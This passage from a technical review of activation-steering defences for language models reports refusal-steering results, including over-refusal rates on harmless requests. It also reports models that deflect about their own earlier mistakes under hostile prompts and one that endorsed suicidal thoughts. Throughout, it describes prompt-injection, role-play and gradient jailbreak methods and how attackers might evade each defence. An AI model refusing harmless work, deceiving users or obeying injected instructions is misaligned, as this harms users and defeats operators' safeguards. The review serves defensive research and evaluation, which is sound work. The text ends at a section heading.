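A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept or behaviour, so turning up the feature for refusal would affect little else. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training.

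Their autoencoder had 24,576 features. They narrowed these to fewer than 100 by keeping those that were active while the model refused one plainly dangerous request. They turned these up one at a time on 250 test prompts and chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently. Their steering sets this feature to a fixed value, either 10 or 12, instead of adding to its current value, so an opposing prompt cannot lower it at that layer.

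They compared steering to a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The single-turn requests and the harmless requests in the table come from the WildGuard dataset. The multi-turn attack, Crescendo, works toward a harmful request over several messages.

| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Multi-turn attack success | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge | School maths |
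|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature set to 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature set to 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering did far better than the system prompt on single requests. Over several turns, the system prompt did slightly better on average and barely reduced the model's general ability, but results varied widely across the five topics and neither method was reliably better. On one topic, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time against the prompt and 45.5% against the stronger steering. On another, it succeeded 6.7% of the time against the prompt and 42.6% against the stronger steering.

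About a third of the multi-turn attacks succeeded even though the prompt text could not change the feature's value. These attacks must have worked through other features or later layers, so the argument that users cannot undo an edit they cannot reach is incomplete.

The lost ability is harder to explain than the over-refusal. At the higher setting, the model's score on the knowledge test fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. A general reluctance to answer does not explain the drop, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to the benchmark questions. They suspect that refusal features are entangled with general ability. Their evidence comes mainly from one feature at one layer, which they chose because the autoencoder fitted the activations best there. A feature less entangled with general ability may exist elsewhere. The system prompt also caused over-refusal,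 making the model refuse 55.2% of harmless questions on XSTest, compared with 45.6% under the stronger steering.

### Steering only harmful requests

Conditional steering tries to escape the trade-off by leaving harmless requests alone. The conditional method of Lee and colleagues makes an on/off decision, and it switched on for mathematics problems. *AlphaSteer* replaces the decision with a learned matrix, Δ, which computes a separate push for each activation:

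h becomes h + strength × Δh

The matrix should satisfy two requirements, where r is the refusal vector:

Δh = 0 for harmless activations

Δh = r for harmful activations

To meet the requirement for harmless activations, the method sets Δ = MP, so that P acts on the activation before M does. P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space of the harmless activations, meaning the directions in which they have no component. P therefore maps a harmless activation to zero, and M leaves it at zero. The method then fits M by least squares so that it maps what P leaves of the harmful activations as closely as possible to r.

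Suppose again that activations have two numbers, and that in every harmless activation the two are equal, as in (1, 1) and (4, 4). The only direction in which such activations have no component is (1, −1). P reduces any activation (a, b) to its part along that direction:

P(a, b) = ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

This is zero whenever a = b. Now suppose that harmful activations lie at (3, 1) and the refusal vector is r = (2, 0). P turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), so M has to turn (1, −1) into (2, 0). An M that subtracts the second number from the first and sets the second to zero does this, and the combined map is:

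Δ(a, b) = (a − b, 0)

With a strength of 1, the harmful activation moves from (3, 1) to (5, 1), while (1, 1) and (4, 4) stay where they are.

The method can also fail in this example. Text that disguises a harmful request by making its activation resemble harmless ones weakens the steering. If the disguise moves the activation to (2, 1.5), the push shrinks to (0.5, 0), a quarter of its intended size. The method can also steer a harmless request of an unfamiliar kind. A request at (2.5, 1) receives a push of (1.5, 0), three quarters of what an undisguised harmful request would get.

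Real harmless activations have some component in almost every direction, so the method collects them from about 14,000 prompts and treats the 60% of directions with the smallest components as empty. Raising that 60% to 99% brought the share of blocked jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B to 98.8%, but it cut the average score on four tests of harmless use from 67.3 to 42.1. The usual setting has the same trade-off, but it is much milder.

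The next table shows the main results. The jailbreak figures are averages over seven kinds of attack on the same 100 harmful questions. The data used to fit the map contained none of these attacks.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless XSTest questions answered | School maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 49% | 92% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain vector | 100% | 4% | 65% |
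| Llama 3.1 8B | Learned map | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 21% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain vector | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Learned map | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25% | 82% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Plain vector | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Learned map | 98% | 79% | 79% |

These strong results are evidence against the view that steering vectors are too unreliable to use, at least for refusal. As expected under the single-scale view, the plain vector blocked nearly all harmful prompts but also many harmless ones. The learned map avoided most of those unnecessary refusals because it varies the steering from prompt to prompt.

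However, a small change in steering strength can determine whether most attacks succeed. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, three attack variants scrambled the order of characters or words. Steering at a strength of 0.4 blocked 2%, 0% and 15% of these attacks, respectively, while the usual strength of 0.5 blocked 99%, 84% and 100%. A slightly stronger attack might also shift the balance between text and steering enough to get through most of the time.

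The map also depends on how well its harmless examples cover what users ask. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 91% to 58%. Leaving out only the mathematics prompts did little harm to performance on mathematics, so the examples don't have to include every subject.

Steering may be most likely to block harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as some questions from chemistry students or crime novelists, and general tests contain few of these. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built *PatchBench* to test for this problem. They started from 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each one, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours, half with the same structure and half with the same alarming words. They tested plain steering and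 three selective methods, including those of Lee and colleagues and *AlphaSteer*, on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Steering that worked well against the harmful variants could also make a model refuse many of the harmless neighbours, even when its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Good scores on general tests, including school mathematics, are therefore weak evidence that a steered model will still answer such harmless requests.

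### How much the attacker knows

All the jailbreaks in these tables are fixed attacks, meaning they were not designed against the steering. Researchers call an attack adaptive when it is designed against the particular defence in place. A more capable attacker can query the defended model repeatedly and revise the text in response to its replies. An attacker who knows the method can build a similar vector from the public weights and practise on it. An attacker with the exact vector and the weights can calculate which changes to the text bring the steered model closer to complying.

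A short attack by someone who knows exactly how the defence works can be weaker than a long search by someone who knows nothing about it.

The hardest test in *AlphaSteer* gave the attacker full access to the steering. It used a gradient attack, which adds meaningless tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly replaces them to make a compliant reply more probable. After 200 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the unsteered model resisted 57.5% of the attacks, the model with a plain vector 79.5%, and the model with the learned map 95.5%. In the main test, which used fixed attacks of the same type, they had resisted 58%, 100% and 97%. The plain vector seems to have become much less effective once the attacker could work against it directly, while the learned map remained almost as effective.

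The 95.5% figure is limited evidence about determined attackers. The attack failed more than half the time against a model with no added defence, so it was not a strong attack. After 200 steps, the attacker's loss, which falls as a compliant reply becomes more probable, was 1.28 for the unsteered model and 1.78 for the learned map. The map slowed the attack, but a longer one could still succeed. The attack also searched for compliance in general. An attacker who understood the map could search for text that makes a harmful activation resemble a harmless one, because the map steers such activations less strongly.

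### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

AI agents use tools to fetch web pages, emails and documents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that material and hopes the agent will obey it, so the opposing instruction comes from neither the operator nor the user. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) used steering against such attacks on five open-weight models with 8 to 106 billion parameters.

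The vector is the difference in mean activation between cases where the model followed an injected instruction and cases where it resisted one. The defence subtracts this vector from the activation at every token of retrieved material, at a few layers, then rescales each activation to its original length. It doesn't directly edit the activations for the user's request or the reply, so a conversation without retrieved material is unchanged.

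This is another way to limit side effects. The learned map varies its steering with the activation, whereas this defence relies on where the text came from, which the operator's software already records. It doesn't need to detect attacks, so an attacker has no detector to fool. Russinovich also tried the learned map from *AlphaSteer* in a pilot, and it did worse than the fixed vector.

Before using a vector, Russinovich checked that subtracting it made the model obey injections less often and that adding it made the model obey them more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding it raised the rate of obedience from 13.5% to 55.8%. The check matters because a vector can distinguish attacks from ordinary text without controlling what the model does. One candidate vector separated the two cleanly, but steering with it left the attack success rate at about 30%.

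Steering lowered the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for agents, from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, depending on the model. When there was no attack, agents completed 93 to 100% as many tasks with steering as without it. The figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is 94% if answers that failed only because of unusual spaces and dashes are counted as correct, and 85% if they are not.

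Steering reduces performance more when an agent has to reason about the steered text. When the test questions themselves arrived as retrieved material, gpt-oss-20b did as well at school mathematics as without steering, but it lost 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 on following detailed instructions. In a separate comparison, random vectors of the same size reduced task completion at least as much as the actual steering vector, so the vector's size seems to cause much of the loss.

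### Attacks on the steered agent

Russinovich tested gpt-oss-20b at every level of attacker knowledge. In some attacks, the attacker tried to make the agent take an action the user had not asked for, such as sending the attacker an email. In others, the attacker tried to change a detail of the action the user had asked for, such as the recipient.

| What the attacker has | Attack | Success without steering | Success with steering |
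|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of attacks | 2,052 replayed attacks from a public contest | 128 | 0 |
| Repeated queries | Up to six rounds of automatic rewriting | 67% | 18% |
| Repeated queries | 24 wordings per case, aimed at changing a detail | 18 of 18 cases | 13 of 18 cases |
| Knowledge of the method | Gradient attack on a rebuilt vector | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| The exact vector | Gradient attack on the steered model | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

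The contest result is less impressive than it looks because only 6% of the attacks worked on this model without steering. All of them had worked in the contest, but against other models.

Automatic rewriting is a better test of whether steering is more robust than written instructions, because the same attacker also faced three text-based defences: reminding the model of its task, repeating the user's request after the retrieved material, and marking that material as untrusted. Attacks succeeded in 47 to 59% of cases against these defences and in 18% against steering. This supports the view that steering is more robust, but its advantage depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering only reduced attack success from 38% to 31%. On gpt-oss-20b, a version with extra training against injections did about as well as steering, with attacks succeeding in 16% of cases.

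The attackers with the most knowledge had little success, but their attacks were not very strong. The attacker who knew the method rebuilt the vector almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.975, and still failed in all 12 cases. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as high as 24%. The attacker with the exact vector succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. But on the unsteered model, the same optimised text worked slightly less often than the plain injection, which succeeded in 26, so the added tokens may have contributed very little. For attacks on details, Russinovich declines to count the gradient attack's failure as evidence of robustness, because it tried to make the model act at once, whereas the model reasoned first in all 306 successful attacks of this kind that he examined.

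The attackers who could only query the model did best, probably because they could change the wording freely while the gradient attacks only added tokens. They succeeded in 3 of 18 cases when they tried to make the agent take a different action, and in 13 when they tried to change a detail, where bland corrections worked as well as impersonating someone in authority. Steering still lowered the success rate per attempt from 71% to 30%, but it failed against a patient attacker, who needs only one success in 24 attempts. The count includes cases in which the agent acted on the injection without reproducing the attacker's exact text. If only exact reproductions count, the attacker succeeded in 1 case, compared with 3 on the unsteered model. The 24 wordings came from the same family that Russinovich used to make the vector, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

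He traced the weakness to where in the text the outcome is determined. A simple classifier could predict quite well whether the model would adopt the attacker's detail from activations at the point where the model wrote it, but barely at all from activations at the injected text. In between, the model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning, which the defence does not steer, and then acted on it. Also steering every token of the reply only reduced successful attacks from 5 to 4 out of 65.

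Steering strength also mattered a lot here. Reducing it by a fifth raised the success rate of a separate set of attacks on details from 9.6% to 59.6%. Because the defence rescales activations to their original length, text that lengthened them by 25% would have the same effect. Russinovich tried 14 ways to write such text, and none lengthened the activations of the injected instruction by more than 0.6%. The margin held in that test, but it is narrow, so an operator would need to check it again after any change to the model or the vector.

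If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document, obeying a malicious instruction injected into it is partly what the user requested. In a fifth of the AgentDojo cases, the user's request gave retrieved text this kind of authority, and all the attacks that still succeeded against the steered gpt-oss-20b were among these cases. In the other 141 cases that Russinovich could score, steering reduced the attack success rate from 39% to zero. He leaves attacks that use this authority to software that tracks where each piece of information came from, because in those attacks the model's activations carry little or none of the signal that the vector removes.

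## Steering the persona against role-play and hostile system prompts

Role-play jailbreaks cast the model as a hacker, an embittered tutor, or someone else who would answer a harmful question. A system prompt can also give the model a dishonest or callous character for a whole conversation. An operator can respond by steering the model toward refusal or by steering its character. The second option is useful because refusing is the wrong reply to some users, such as one in distress.

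### Turning a character trait into a vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for computing these vectors in *Persona Vectors* in July 2025. A language model turns an ordinary-language description of the trait into pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and writes questions whose answers could show the trait. For impoliteness, one prompt asks for harsh replies and the other for respectful ones. The target model answers the questions under both prompts, and a judge model grades how strongly each answer shows the trait. The vector is the mean activation for replies that show the trait minus the mean for replies that do not, with activations averaged over all the tokens of each reply.

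The grading matters because a model asked to be cruel may refuse. Without grading, the average would include refusals, and the vector would partly represent refusing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied the recipe to 240 traits and kept a trait only if enough of its contrasting pairs differed by at least 50 points out of 100.

A persona vector captures the average effect of a system prompt on the model's activations. Vectors made from ordinary requests can fit opposing prompts badly. A persona vector may help with these prompts because it comes partly from prompts that push the model into an unwanted character.

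### The axis between role-player and assistant

An operator can't make a vector for every character a user might invent. Lu and colleagues looked instead for one direction that separates a model's ordinary manner from role-play in general. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and combined them with 240 questions. This gave 1,200 replies per role from each of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model sorted the replies by whether they played the role fully, partly or not at all. Each model also answered the same questions without a role, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

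At every layer, they then computed:

Assistant Axis = (average activation in default replies) − (average over the fully played roles)

Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked whether the Assistant Axis reflects how the model organises characters. They computed the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the default replies. Characters such as bards, ghosts and hermits are at one end, and consultants, reviewers and analysts are at the other. The default replies lie almost at the consultants' end. The computed direction and the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

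When Qwen played a debugger and the researchers asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they were given.

When Lu and colleagues added the axis to versions of Gemma and Llama that had not yet been trained as assistants, the models more often completed sentences such as "My job is to" by describing themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. The axis is therefore not specific to safety. On ordinary chat data, all the directions that distinguish roles, including this axis, together accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations. A prompt can therefore change much of a reply without moving the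 model along the axis.

### A test with 1,100 role-play jailbreaks

For the jailbreak test, Lu and colleagues drew 1,100 combinations of a system prompt and a harmful question from an existing collection, covering 44 categories of harm. The system prompts cast the model as characters such as an eco-extremist or a crooked private investigator. The three models gave harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when they received the questions without the characters. A human grader agreed with the automated judge on 91.6% of a sample of 200 replies.

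Adding a vector toward the assistant persona at one middle layer sharply reduced harmful answers in all three models. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but most of the time the steered models gave a harmless answer. Playing an eco-extremist, the unsteered Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses, while the steered Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

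This is a better failure than the refusal vector's, which made a model decline to discuss yoga. But a low refusal count can hide a loss of usefulness. When the steered Qwen was cast as a hacker and asked how to avoid detection, it recommended encryption, strong passwords and regular updates, which doesn't answer the question. A novelist researching a villain might get an equally bland answer, and neither the harm rate nor the refusal rate would show it. Redirection was also sometimes incomplete. Llama, cast as a cyberbully, dropped the menacing first person but still listed negative comments and posts as ways to express frustration.

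### Setting a floor instead of adding a constant

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, warns in its post about the research that constant steering toward the assistant risks harming a model's capabilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if it lies too far from the assistant:

h becomes h − v × min(h · v − t, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, so h · v is the activation's position along the axis. The threshold t is the lowest position allowed, even though the method is called "capping".

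If t = 5, an activation at position 2 gives h · v − t = −3. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the activation to 5. An activation at position 7 gives 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the formula leaves it unchanged. Adding 3v to every activation would also move the first one to 5, but it would needlessly push the second from 7 to 10.

The two methods differ most when the opposing prompt is strong. If role-play lowers the activation to −20, adding 3v raises it only to −17, while capping still returns it to 5. No prompt can keep the activation below 5 along this direction at this layer, though a prompt can still affect the model through other directions or later layers.

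The choice of layers suggests this happens. Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at various depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, well past the middle layers that most steering targets.

To set the floor, the researchers measured the positions of 912,000 replies along the axis, some in the default manner and others in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the floor and found that the 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving ability. They also report that the average default reply lies at about the 25th percentile. This is hard to reconcile with default replies being near the top of the axis, unless the researchers counted percentiles from the assistant's end.

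If the floor is at the default average, many normal replies must fall below it. Capping would then make frequent small corrections to ordinary conversations as well as large ones to role-play, and Anthropic's description of the method as leaving most behaviour untouched would be somewhat overstated.

### How many attacks still worked

Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores. Anthropic's post reports a reduction of roughly 50%. According to *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article on the research from the education company DeepLearning.AI, harmful answers on the 1,100 jailbreaks fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. Both rates fell by about half, which is closer to Anthropic's figure than to the paper's.

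So between a third and two fifths of the attacks still worked. Without the role-play, at most 4.5% of the questions had produced a harmful answer, so capping removed only about half of the harmful answers that the characters had added. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor based on results for jailbreaks from this collection, which is older than the method. New role-play prompts might succeed more often, especially if their author knew about the cap.

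An attacker who knows about the cap could look for prompts that get a harmful answer while the model stays in its usual manner, leaving the cap nothing to correct. Plain harmful questions seldom work because the model is trained to refuse them, but Lu and colleagues did not test disguised requests that keep the assistant's tone.

The benchmarks covered instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. A few scores rose slightly, including Qwen's in mathematics, from 81% to 83%, and Llama's in emotional intelligence, from 83.1% to 84.1%. None of the four benchmarks includes fiction or harmless role-play, where keeping the model close to the assistant persona would probably do the most harm. In one printed conversation, the capped Qwen still played a broker of inside information, but it refused the user's unethical requests or offered legal alternatives.

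Lu and colleagues found that internal edits can weaken role-play attacks. They did not test a written safety instruction against the same jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether the edits work better than a prompt defence.

### Conversations that move the model without a jailbreak

A model can also move away from the assistant persona when nobody is attacking it. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. They had three commercial and open-weight models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2) play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three target models, which had no system prompt. Each simulated user had 100 conversations with each target model in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks about personal troubles, and philosophical discussions about AI.

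The models stayed close to the assistant persona throughout coding conversations. They moved farthest from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. They tended to be near the persona after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and far from it after emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a distinctive literary voice.

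Lu and colleagues then tested how well the user's latest message predicted the model's next position on the axis. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and fitted a regression. The message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

The model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message. The simpler explanation for "drift" is that the user's messages change over the conversation and the model's position changes with them, not that displacement builds up by itself, as the word suggests. The low figure for movement fits this explanation, since movement also depends on the previous message, which the regression did not include. Earlier turns may still matter indirectly by influencing what the user writes next.

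In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Qwen moved far from the assistant persona and gave unethical advice. It quickly returned to its normal range when the user asked a series of ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

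A model's distance from the assistant persona only roughly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and an innocent question, then a harmful one. The farther a model was from the assistant after its first reply, the more often it answered the harmful question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely answered it. But models playing angels were about as far from the assistant as models playing demons, so a cap on this axis restrains both, even though the demons gave more harmful answers.

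Capping also helped in a few conversations chosen to show drift at its worst. In one, a user became convinced that they had awakened a conscious AI, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen's replies were more measured, and Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested turning to other people. A real user would have reacted to the changed replies, so a replay shows only how the model responds to a fixed script.

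### Steering under hostile system prompts

A hostile system prompt is a harder case in one respect, because it applies throughout the conversation and has the most authority. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering against such prompts in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B.

In the honesty test, the system prompt gives the model a job and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as overlooking a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. The honest and hostile versions of the prompt differ only in the final instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. A judge model scores the reply from 0 to 100, and leaving out the mistake counts as dishonest. In the compassion test, users describe emotional difficulties, and the hostile prompt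 asks for dismissive replies.

Herbster and colleagues found the steering direction by training a simple classifier on activations from 50 scenarios, each answered under both kinds of prompt. For three of the four combinations of model and trait, the direction was almost parallel to the difference in means. The classifier also gives a boundary, m, between activations typical of good and bad replies. Two of their three steering methods use this boundary.

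The fixed method adds the same vector to every activation. The target method leaves activations above the boundary alone and moves all those below it to one chosen position on the good side. The mirror method also spares activations above the boundary, but corrects the others in proportion to how far below it they are. With v of length 1, it works as follows:

If h · v is below m, h becomes h + 2 × strength × (m − h · v) × v

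Suppose the boundary is 5, the target is 9 and the mirror method's strength is 1. The target method moves activations of 4.9 and −20 to 9, while the mirror method moves them to 5.1 and 30, respectively. Under the mirror method, a prompt that pushes the activation further below the boundary therefore produces a larger upward correction.

Both methods push activations well beyond typical values. In the honesty test, the mirror method ran at a strength of 4, and the target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. These standard deviations are for whole-reply averages, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still far outside the normal range. Activation capping, by contrast, raises activations only to a level the model often reaches without steering.

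The scores below are for each method's best settings. "Reply only" means that steering started when the model began to write and did not cover the prompt.

| Condition | Honesty, Llama | Honesty, Qwen | Compassion, Llama | Compassion, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 94 | 81 | 83 |
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | 31 | 25 | 20 |
| Hostile prompt, fixed | 75 | 80 | 78 | 71 |
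| Hostile prompt, target | 77 | 66 | 75 | 77 |
| Hostile prompt, mirror | 62 | 54 | 71 | 78 |
| Hostile prompt, fixed, reply only | 38 | 45 | 62 | 60 |
| Hostile prompt, target, reply only | 42 | 47 | 62 | 58 |
| Hostile prompt, mirror, reply only | 42 | 39 | 62 | 58 |

Steering every token restored most of the lost compassion with all three methods, but honesty was harder to restore. The best method recovered a little over three quarters of the lost honesty in each model, while the mirror method recovered just over a third in Qwen. The fixed method, which is the simplest, did at least as well as the others on honesty.

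Steering the reply alone recovered at most about a quarter of the lost honesty, so much of the benefit must come from changing how the model processes the hostile instruction while reading it. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering at this stage weakens the instruction before the reply begins. Russinovich's defence for agents similarly steers the retrieved text instead of the reply. An operator who steers only the reply, perhaps to preserve the model's understanding of the prompt, may lose most of the protection.

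The test favoured steering in some ways, because the hostile prompts used to find the direction were of the same kind as those in the test, and the researchers appear to have chosen the layers and strengths by their results on the test scenarios. They also tried the honesty vector on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. Llama's share of honest answers there rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with the fixed method and 75.5% with the mirror method, so the vector evidently does more than undo one style of instruction. As in the work on capping, however, the researchers did not compare steering with a written defence, such as an honest instruction placed after the hostile one.

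### Fluent replies and lost knowledge

Herbster and colleagues had the judge score coherence separately from honesty and compassion. With a good system prompt, the models scored 94 or 95 out of 100 for coherence. When steering covered every token, they scored between 87 and 95, so replies stayed readable. When choosing the settings, Herbster and colleagues had ruled out any that lowered coherence below 90% of the normal score.

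Honesty steering reduced Llama's accuracy more than its fluency suggested. Without steering, Llama correctly answered 82.2% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy fell to 78.9% with the mirror method, about 69% with the fixed method and 65.8% with the target method. The target method was meant to leave activations unchanged if they needed no correction, but Llama's activations for neutral text often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method moved many of them to the distant target. The mirror method did less damage because it barely moves activations just below the boundary.

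The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the operator cares more about the steered trait or the model's knowledge. On honesty in Llama, the mirror method scored 15 points lower than the target method but kept 13 more points on the knowledge test.

The effects also lasted over several turns in Llama. In 20 scenarios, a simulated user questioned the model for five turns about different aspects of a failure it was hiding. In 40 others, a distressed user talked to it for ten turns. All three methods maintained honesty or compassion, but with the fixed method, coherence fell over the ten-turn conversations. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply also rose from about 4% to 18%. The target method caused less repetition, and the mirror method caused the least.

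### Traits that barely respond

Traits other than honesty and compassion may respond less well to steering. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made persona vectors for 53 traits, covering general personality, the behaviour of clinicians and primary school teachers, and the work of AI agents. They tested the vectors in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, increasing the steering strength in steps from 0 to 2.5, and had a judge model score each trait from 0 to 100.

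A trait counted as natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. It was steerable if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10 points. It was intractable if it started below 70 and hardly rose, or if the model would not produce the examples needed to make a vector.

Qwen had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one intractable one, while gpt-oss-20b had 18, 29 and five. gpt-oss-20b also refused to supply examples of an evil character. All nine traits for agents, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. Steering had the greatest effect on traits the models don't usually show, including exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. A psychologist judged ten of the 17 clinician traits undesirable, including premature reassurance and excessive intimacy, and none of the ten was natural in either model.

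Steering seems unable to strengthen the traits worth protecting, possibly because a trait that already scores 80 has little room to rise. In the tests by Herbster and colleagues, compassion also scored just over 80 under a good prompt, but fell to 25 or less under a hostile one, and steering brought it back above 70. A trait may therefore seem fixed under ordinary prompts and become steerable once a prompt has suppressed it. Zeng, Emami and Choi tested neither opposing prompts nor negative steering strengths, so their categories don't predict which traits a vector could protect.

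Although the model refused to supply examples of evil, the researchers could still make a vector from a publicly available variant of gpt-oss-20b whose further training had weakened its ethical restraint. Adding this vector to the original model raised the average evil score to about 62 at the best setting, though individual replies varied widely. In some replies, the model's written reasoning included a remark that it was heading toward harmful content, and the model then changed direction. Safety training can therefore block the usual way of making a vector and still leave the model open to steering with one made another way, at least by someone who can edit its activations.

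Zeng, Emami and Choi also steered Qwen toward two traits at once, testing all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits at the highest strengths in the study. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one prevailed over the other in 67, and both weakened substantially in 40. All 40 of those pairs combined two steerable traits, so vectors that work well separately may fail together, and an operator has to test the combination. Traits might interfere less at lower strengths.

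### From experiments to deployed models

Lu and colleagues list the use of capping in production as an open problem. Anthropic built a public research demonstration with Neuronpedia, a platform for studying the insides of models, where people can chat with a standard model and a capped one and follow their positions on the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues also suggest using the axis to monitor deployed models without editing their activations, so that an operator could respond to a large shift in some other way.

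Zeng, Emami and Choi tested only open-weight models, which answered without the step-by-step reasoning that many current models write first. The gpt-oss-20b result suggests that reasoning matters, because it gave that model another chance to reject the character imposed by a vector. Reasoning might also give a model another chance to return to a role that the prompt demands. The researchers advise against using persona steering directly in therapy, education, law or medicine without expert review, human oversight and further testing.

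## Whether steering lasts through long replies and long conversations

A system message stays at the top of the conversation while the text below it grows. After twenty exchanges, an instruction to be careful may be one sentence among thousands of words, and the model may give it less attention. The operator's software, however, adds the steering vector with the same strength at every token. Steering should therefore outlast a written instruction, and its advantage should grow with every turn.

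This argument assumes that the steering vector keeps having the same effect. But later replies also depend on the model's earlier replies, which it tends to stay consistent with, and on what the user has argued in between. This text could outweigh the vector. Or, since the model wrote its earlier replies under steering, they could strengthen the vector's effect until it damages the writing.

### How steering builds up

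While writing a reply, a model reads the keys and values stored in the KV cache for earlier tokens. Steering at one layer alters the activations from which later layers compute their keys and values. The vector then affects the next token directly and also, in diluted form, through the stored values of the steered tokens before it.

As an invented example, suppose steering shifts an activation by 1, and each of 16 later layers adds 5% of the shift stored in the cache for earlier tokens. At the start of the first reply, the cache holds no steered tokens, so the shift stays at 1. Late in a conversation that consists almost entirely of steered replies, the shift grows by 5% at each layer and reaches about 2.2. A strength that suits the first reply could therefore be too high for the twentieth.

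Stored values affect only later layers, so the number of layers limits this growth. But if steering makes the model repeat a phrase, each repetition makes another more likely, with no such limit. Recomputing the conversation without steering would clear the steered values from the cache but leave the repeated phrases in the text.

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites a finding from *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang and colleagues, 2026) that steering the residual stream degrades over ten turns. Kang and colleagues address this by intervening in the attention mechanism, which controls what each new token takes from the cache.

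Another option is to steer briefly and let the cache carry the effect forward. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) tested this on four models and five tasks. Steering a few tokens, sometimes only one, often preserved more of the model's general ability than steering every token, with a similar degree of control. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, steering one existing token changes an attention head's output exactly as adding one token to the prompt would. This suggests that brief steering may avoid the build-up but fade in long conversations as a written instruction does, because the steered token has to compete for attention with every token that follows.

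### Twenty turns with a fixed set of questions

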